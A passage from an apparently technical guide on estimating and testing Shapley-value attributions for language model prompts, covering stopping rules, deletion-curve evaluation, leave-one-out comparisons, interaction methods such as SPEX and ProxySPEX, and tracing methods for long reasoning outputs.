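The last column shows the average distance between a heading's rank in one run and its rank by average score. Three headings had the same rank in every run. The other three have nearly equal scores, and if their order were random, the expected shifts would be 1, 0.67 and 1. The measured shifts almost exactly match these values, so a single run gives no useful information about the order of these three. Based on the published confidence intervals, separating the operational risks from the strategic ones would take roughly 100 runs if their errors are independent, so reporting a tie is more sensible.

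A language model that grades the answers adds noise that repeated grading doesn't reveal. In *MaxShapley*, two answers with the same meaning received average grades of 0.3 and 1.0 over ten runs at temperature 0. Grades for identical text varied little between runs, so repetition alone would have made the judge seem reliable. Rephrasing a few answers and grading them again is a better check. Grading errors also gave irrelevant sources tiny scores in an unstable order, so the experiments set scores below 0.05 to zero for most of the methods compared.

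Even perfectly stable scores describe only one version of a model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when input features are correlated, no complete ranking can both reflect each trained model and stay the same after retraining. Their evidence comes mostly from tabular data, so it is little guide to how much rankings of text would change. Still, differences in scores between model versions may not all come from sampling.

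### When to stop

The number of permutations needed depends on the text, so it is better to measure stability during the run than to fix T in advance. A practical procedure has five steps:

1. Decide what has to be stable, such as the three most important documents, and how much agreement is enough.
2. Run the whole program with about five seeds and perhaps 20 permutations each. Every seed needs its own permutations, its own stored answers and its own choice of spans to open.
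3. Compute each player's standard error and compare it with the spread of its scores across seeds.
4. Measure the overlap of the top k players and the rank correlation for every pair of runs.
5. Add permutations until the stopping rule is met or the budget runs out, then combine all the runs into the final scores.

*XU-RS* (2026), which explains the uncertainty in a language model's answers, gives an example of criteria for stability. Its checks on a Llama model used 20 multiple-choice questions and required a median rank correlation of at least 0.90 between runs for the sections of the prompt, the same highest-scoring answer option in at least 80% of cases, and an average overlap of at least 75% among the top 20 tokens. These thresholds are conventions, but choosing them beforehand prevents a user from accepting whatever agreement the runs happen to produce. *XU-RS* also notes that some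 of its comparisons reuse the same calculations, so they are not independent replications. The same problem arises if several seeds use one set of stored answers.

In the third step, a large spread across seeds with small standard errors suggests that the standard errors miss a source of variation, often that the runs chose different spans. If the runs opened different documents, adding permutations at the word level won't help, and the extra calls should go to the document level. A player that never changed the answer needs separate treatment because its estimated standard error is zero. If v is 0 or 1 and adding the player never lowers it, the 95% upper limit on the player's score is about 3/T, or 3% after 100 permutations.

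The fourth step measures the overlap between runs of 20 permutations, but the final scores use all 100. If the runs of 20 correlate at 0.60, the formula above gives λ ≈ 13, and two sets of 100 permutations should correlate at about 0.88.

For the fifth step, *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) proposes stopping when the largest standard deviation of any score is a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. It also forecasts how many more samples are needed from the rate at which the variance falls. The software package *shapr* (2025) applies a similar rule in rounds. It samples some coalitions, estimates the variance by *bootstrapping* (recomputing the scores on random resamples of the coalitions), and samples more if the variance is too large.

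The 1% setting is too strict for long texts. For 50 documents with scores from 0 to 0.35, where v is 0 or 1, it requires about 18,600 permutations, or 930,000 calls. A 10% setting requires about 190 permutations, or 9,300 calls.

If only the top k matter, much of that accuracy is unnecessary. *SHAP@k* (2023) puts a confidence interval around each score and compares the selected player with the lowest lower limit to the unselected player with the highest upper limit. Sampling stops when their intervals overlap by no more than a chosen tolerance. Suppose k is 3, and the third and fourth of 50 documents have scores of 0.20 and 0.08. Separating their intervals completely, with 95% confidence across all 50 documents, takes about 340 permutations. Because both scores come from the same passes, the program can instead record the difference between the two documents in each permutation. About 210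 permutations are then enough, even with an allowance for all 141 pairs of a selected and an unselected document.

Checking the stopping rule after every permutation would make it too easy to stop on a result that looks stable only by chance. A simple remedy is to plan a few checks, say after 100, 200 and 400 permutations, and divide the allowed error probability among them.

When only a few players' ranks are still uncertain, further full passes waste calls. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) describes StableSHAP, which directs its samples to players whose place in the top k is uncertain. In its example, the leading feature needed only the initial 100 samples because it ranked first by a wide margin. With 50 documents, a full pass takes 50 calls, but measuring two disputed documents takes four calls per order, one before and one after each enters.

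The order of some players will stay unresolved however many calls the program makes. SPRT-SHAP, another method in the same paper, gave more stable rankings than StableSHAP but didn't always reach a decision. The program therefore needs a limit on calls, and it should report any players it still can't separate at that limit as tied.

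## Testing the scores against the model and against cheaper methods

Scores can be stable and still misdescribe the model. Leave-one-out uses no random sampling, so with a fixed value function it gives the same scores on every run, but in the three-clue game it scores every clue zero. Checking whether a ranking reflects what the model relies on requires changing the text and observing the output.

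### Removing the top-ranked text

The usual test is a *perturbation curve*. A program removes units from the full prompt one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the total drop in v after each removal. If the ranking is good, the curve rises steeply because the first removals take away what the answer depended on. The area under the curve summarizes the result in one number.

Because units differ in length, Monteiro Paes and colleagues rank them by score per token. A 3-token phrase that scores 0.3 is removed before a 12-token phrase that scores 0.6, because it scores 0.1 per token and the longer phrase scores 0.05. They stop when at least 20% of the tokens are gone and average the curves over 500 or 1,000 texts.

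The curve depends only on how the scores rank the units. Doubling every score would leave the curve unchanged, so it can't show that a clause deserves 30% of the credit.

The test also usually removes text the same way the scoring method does. If deleting a word changes the output because it garbles the sentence, the word gets a high score and then causes a large fall in the test. Scoring with deletion and testing with attention masking would expose some of these cases. A random ranking is another useful baseline, since removing any fifth of a text does some damage.

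A good curve isn't evidence of accurate Shapley values either. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, worth 0.6, and a third states a different fact, worth 0.25. The Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.25. Removing the sentences in that order leaves v unchanged after one removal and lowers it by 0.6 after two. The leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 0.25, so the test removes the third sentence first, which lowers v by 0.25. If the test stops after one removal, leave-one-out scores better than the exact Shapley values.

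Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use a test that does depend on the size of the scores. They remove random sets of units, predict v from the scores, and compute

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors)/(sum of squared deviations of v from its mean).

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the mean. Even exact Shapley values can have a negative R². If four documents each contain the answer and v is 1 whenever at least one is present, each document has a Shapley value of 1/4. Adding up the scores predicts 1/4 for a single document, but the true value is 1. Over all 16 coalitions, R² is −3.3. A low R² therefore means that the scores don't add up to the value of each coalition, and the Shapley axioms don't require them to.

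### How close leave-one-out comes

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested three scoring rules inside MExGen, their multi-level method:

- leave-one-out
- C-LIME, a linear regression on prompts that lack at most two or three units
- L-SHAP, a Shapley average over a unit and its nearest neighbours, with the rest of the text in place.

All three used the same linguistic units and the same refinement rule. The comparison method was SHAP's partition explainer, which was given as many model calls as C-LIME or L-SHAP, whichever used more. XSUM and CNN/DM contain news articles to summarize, and SQuAD contains questions about single paragraphs. A larger area is better.

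| Dataset and model | L-SHAP | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | Partition explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBART | 13.8 | 13.6 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| XSUM, Llama-3-8B | 22.2 | 22.4 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/DM, DistilBART | 14.7 | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/DM, Flan-UL2 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| CNN/DM, Llama-3-8B | 26.3 | 26.4 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 61.1 | 62.7 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
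| SQuAD, Llama-3-8B | 57.0 | 56.4 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

The area covers 20 percentage points of removed text, so an area of 57.0 means the output measure fell by 2.85 on average. That measure differs between models, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

The partition explainer did best only once, on CNN/DM with Flan-UL2, but the MExGen curves were still higher there for the first 5% of tokens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that the partition explainer catches up because it removes larger pieces of text when computing scores and so finds larger effects. On SQuAD with Flan-T5-Large, the partition explainer overtook the MExGen variants after 8% to 13% of the tokens. The 20% cut-off therefore affects which method does best.

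Leave-one-out is close behind L-SHAP in seven rows and just ahead of it in the other, CNN/DM with Flan-UL2. In those seven rows, it achieves 61% to 95% of L-SHAP's lead over the partition explainer. It also needs fewer calls. At the Llama-3 settings, a paragraph of five 24-word sentences with one sentence opened takes about 30 calls with leave-one-out, about 110 with L-SHAP and about 125 with C-LIME. On Flan-UL2 and Llama-3, all three variants use leave-one-out to choose which sentences to open, so the Shapley average affects only the finer scores.

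Shapley averaging therefore explains little of MExGen's lead. The hierarchy of sentences, phrases and words may explain much more, but the partition explainer also refines a hierarchy, so refinement alone can't explain the advantage. One likely cause is that the partition explainer had too few calls to finish its binary tree. 125 calls aren't enough for a balanced tree of even 16 tokens, so many words in the paragraph share a score with their neighbours.

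Another likely cause is that MExGen removes only a few units at a time, as the test does at the start. Monteiro Paes and colleagues have some direct evidence for this from XSUM with DistilBART, where C-LIME did clearly better than ordinary LIME with the same units and the same number of calls. Ordinary LIME can remove any number of units at once. None of the methods in the table samples permutations over a hierarchy of spans, so the comparison doesn't test Owen values estimated that way.

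Their user study gives no reason to prefer the methods that did best on the deletion test. The 88 practitioners judged C-LIME more faithful than L-SHAP (p = 0.011), although the two had nearly equal areas. Their ratings of the partition explainer didn't differ significantly from those of either method, although its area on the same model and dataset was about 30% smaller. They also had no significant preference between highlighting whole sentences and highlighting a mix of sentences and phrases (44% against 56%). The fact that people find a heatmap convincing is therefore weak evidence that its scores are right.

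The alternative that takes the least compute is to ask the model which parts of the text it used. This needs one extra call, but gives only an order, not scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues numbered the units and asked two models to rank them. With log-probability as the measure, Granite-3.3-8B's ranking had an area of 9.5 on XSUM, compared with 19.0 for L-SHAP. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 13.5 on CNN/DM, the same as leave-one-out and just below C-LIME's 14.1. Both models are well behind current ones, so a newer model's ranking is worth including in any test.

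### Two documents with the same answer

The main argument for Shapley values over leave-one-out is that they give credit to repeated information. If two of ten retrieved documents state the answer, leave-one-out gives all ten a score of zero, while the Shapley values are 1/2 for each of the two and zero for the rest.

A perturbation curve shows this difference. Removing in order of Shapley score takes out both documents first, and v falls from 1 to 0 after two steps. Leave-one-out produces a ten-way tie. Breaking it at random gives only a 1 in 45 chance that the first two removals include both documents, and removing both takes 7.3 steps on average.

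Leave-one-out may therefore have done well because the test texts contain little repetition. A SQuAD paragraph, for example, usually gives its answer only once. Even in repetitive texts, comparing leave-one-out with L-SHAP wouldn't reveal the problem if the copies were too far apart to be neighbours, because L-SHAP would also give both copies a score of zero.

One extra call, on the empty prompt, provides a partial check for redundancy. If the leave-one-out scores add up to much less than v(N) − v(∅), some of the evidence is probably redundant. In this example, the scores add up to 0, while v(N) − v(∅) is 1. A sum close to v(N) − v(∅) makes redundancy less likely but doesn't rule it out, because facts that the answer requires together raise the sum and can hide the effect of repetition.

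Where repetition is unlikely, hierarchical leave-one-out is hard to beat for the number of model calls it needs. For the prompt of 10 documents, 50 sentences and 1,000 words, scoring every document, the sentences in one document and the words in one sentence takes 36 calls: one for the full text, 10 for documents, 5 for sentences and 20 for words. The three-level sampling procedure with 100 permutations takes 5,700 calls.

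Liu and colleagues reduce the computation further in AttriBoT by running the removals on a smaller model from the same family. On questions that need several documents, the sentence scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. It is safer to use the small model to shortlist passages for the large one. The ten passages that the 8-billion-parameter model scored highest included 85% of those that the large model scored unusually high. AttriBoT is therefore a good choice for routine checks on many answers, but it still gives repeated evidence a score of zero.

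### Shapley values in a small window

L-SHAP and sliding windows are a compromise between leave-one-out and the full Shapley value. For Llama-3, L-SHAP uses one neighbour on each side. It measures how far v falls when a unit is removed while both, one or neither of its neighbours are present, then averages the results with the Shapley weights for three players. A sliding window of three uses the same weights but also averages over the windows that contain the unit. If the program stores its results, both methods take about four calls per unit, or about 4,000 for 1,000 words. They suit short expressions such as "may not sublet", where the interacting words are next to each other.

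Sliding-window scores can add up to the wrong total and give different credit to features that contribute equally. Naudot and colleagues give an example with four features, a, b, c and d. The value is 1 for {a, b} and for {b, c}, 2 for all four, and 0 for every other coalition. With a window of two, they report scores of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 0, which add up to 5/4 instead of 2. Features a and c contribute equally to every coalition but get different scores.

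Their calculation leaves out the features outside the window, but their algorithm keeps them in the prompt. Following the algorithm gives scores of 1, 1, 3/4 and 1/2, which add up to 13/4. The conclusion still holds, because the total isn't 2 and a and c still differ, but the correction changes the direction of the error. Rescaling the scores to fix the total would still leave the wrong division between a and c.

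### Models that predict the scores

Someone explaining the same model on many similar texts can train a second model to predict the scores. Yang and colleagues did this for the two BERT classifiers in their stability study. They scored thousands of texts with 25 permutations each, then trained another BERT model to predict each token's score from the text alone. A prediction takes less than 50 milliseconds, which is up to 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 samples.

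The table shows how well each method's ranking correlates with a reference run of 25 permutations. Two such runs correlate with each other at 0.84 on Yelp and 0.75 on MNLI.

| Method | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 2 permutations | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 3 permutations | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 5 permutations | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Trained predictor | 0.61 | 0.42 |
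| Trained predictor plus 5 permutations | 0.71 | 0.57 |

The predictor is about as accurate as sampling three permutations on Yelp and two on MNLI. Starting further sampling from its predictions helps, but the gain is only 0.02 by the fifth permutation.

Training a predictor is worthwhile only for large numbers of texts. Yang and colleagues found that about 5,000 Yelp reviews were enough for good performance. At 184 seconds per review, scoring them takes about 256 hours on one A100. Running three permutations instead would take about 22 seconds per review, so the predictor starts to save time after roughly 42,000 reviews. It also transferred fairly well to film reviews, where its scores had a correlation of about 0.50 with those from 25 permutations.

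The predictor never calls the model it explains, so it can only apply patterns learned from its training texts. It would probably miss an unusual cause, such as an instruction an attacker planted in a document. It also needs new training data when the model changes. Yang and colleagues tested it only on BERT, whose inputs are far shorter than a forty-page lease.

Seq2SHAP, which Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues built for models that answer questions about images, uses more information. It passes the token vectors from the model's middle layer through a small network, which outputs the scores. Each explanation takes two runs of the model and one of the network, and the method is 187 times faster than KernelSHAP. It needs access to the model's internal vectors, and its network learns the scores for one particular value function.

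*TokenShapley* uses a different stand-in and needs no training. It compares the text before each context token with the text before a given answer token, then lets the tokens with the most similar preceding text vote on what comes next. Computing exact Shapley values for this voting game takes a number of steps that grows only with the square of the number of tokens. The scores help find where a number or name in the answer came from, but they are exact only for the vote, and the language model may have produced the word for another reason.

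### Effects that belong to several words

A single score per word can mislead even when it is exact. Kang and colleagues give the example of a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words credit "never" and "fails" separately, although either word alone would suggest criticism. *SPEX* scores the pair instead.

It writes the value function as a sum over sets of units T:

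v(S) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^|S ∩ T|.

Each term changes sign whenever a unit of T enters the prompt, and a large F(T) means that the units in T act together. There are 2ⁿ terms, but *SPEX* assumes that only a few matter and that most of those involve no more than about five units. It chooses which units to hide using an error-correcting code, a tool for recovering messages from noisy transmissions. Each important set leaves a distinctive pattern of sign changes in the outputs, which a decoder uses to identify the set.

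This takes about 20,000 calls for 100 units. The number grows only logarithmically, so 1,000 units would take about 30,000 at the same settings.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of calls about tenfold on the tasks where they compared the two methods. They hide random sets of units, record the model's outputs, and fit *gradient-boosted trees* to them, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A program can then compute F(T) directly from the trees.

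Trees work well here because the interactions are usually nested. In two tasks, more than 80% of the sets formed by dropping one unit from one of the strongest interactions were also among the strongest. On four datasets, the fitted trees predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% better than a regression with one score per unit.

Shapley values follow from F without further model calls:

φᵢ = −2 · Σ F(T)/|T|, summed over the sets T that contain i and have an odd number of members.

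In the three-clue game, F is −1/4 for each single clue, 0 for each pair and 1/4 for all three. Each clue therefore gets −2 · (−1/4 + 1/12) = 1/3, as before. The fitted trees could also serve as the quickly computed game w in a control variate, because their Shapley values are known and they can include interactions among three or more units.

Each random set hides about half of the units, so the trees may be less accurate for nearly full and nearly empty prompts, which also count towards Shapley values.

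*ProxySPEX* is a good choice when a user wants to know which sentences the model combined. Butler and colleagues use between 2 and 8 times n · log₂ n calls, which is about 560 to 2,300 for 50 sentences. For 1,000 words, that rises to between 20,000 and 80,000, compared with 5,700 for the three-level procedure. It is therefore more practical to look for interactions among sentences first, and then among words only inside the sentences that matter.

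### Answers after long reasoning

Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before a short answer, which creates a problem for every method that removes text. Having the model reason afresh for each coalition is slow. At the H100 speed given earlier, writing 5,000 tokens takes about 34 seconds, so 5,700 calls would take about 53 hours if run one at a time. If the program instead keeps the original reasoning in the prompt, removing the source of a relevant fact has little effect on the answer, because the reasoning already contains that fact.

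*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar effect with a method that traces relevance through the model's layers. The key tokens in each question's input were known. As the reasoning became longer, its share of the total score rose from about 80% to over 90%, and the share of key tokens that scored in the top 10% of the input fell from 26% to below 10%.

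Their own method, FlashTrace, traces the answer back in several hops:

1. Measure how much each earlier token contributes to the model's internal representation of the answer.
2. Take the reasoning tokens that contributed, weight them by their scores, and trace them back in the same way.
3. Repeat the second step if necessary, so that more of the score reaches the original input.

The measure compares two vectors, the representation Y and the part Z that came from a given token:

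max(0, ‖Y‖ − ‖Y − Z‖),

where ‖Y‖ is the sum of the absolute values of Y's entries. If Y = (3, 1) and Z = (2, 0), the score is 4 − 2 = 2. FlashTrace adds up the contributions to all the answer's tokens before it applies the formula, so it can treat a long answer as one target. Each hop takes about as much computation as one run of the model, and Pan and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 130 times over earlier methods.

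FlashTrace is the better choice when the reasoning is too long to repeat and the user has the model's weights. Its scores measure how much information flows from a token, which can differ from the effect of removing it. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this and use deletion tests to check that the scores predict that effect. The formula also never gives a negative score, so it can't identify text that made the answer less likely. If Z = (−1, 0) in the example, the difference is 4 − 5 = −1, but the score is 0.

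*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu et al., 2026) provides signed scores that estimate how the log-probability of the response would change if a token were masked. It multiplies the change in the token's input vector by a slope calculated backwards through the network. On a model with standard attention, *DeltaTrace* beat FlashTrace on most deletion tests. It also found 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant text in searches for facts hidden in long documents.

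Either method can produce a shortlist of passages to test more directly. For ten passages, a program can remove each one in turn and let the model reason again. This takes 11 calls, including one with the full prompt, or about six minutes at the speed above. Repeating the full prompt a few times shows how much the answer varies when nothing is removed. If listed passages repeat one another, the program should also remove them together.
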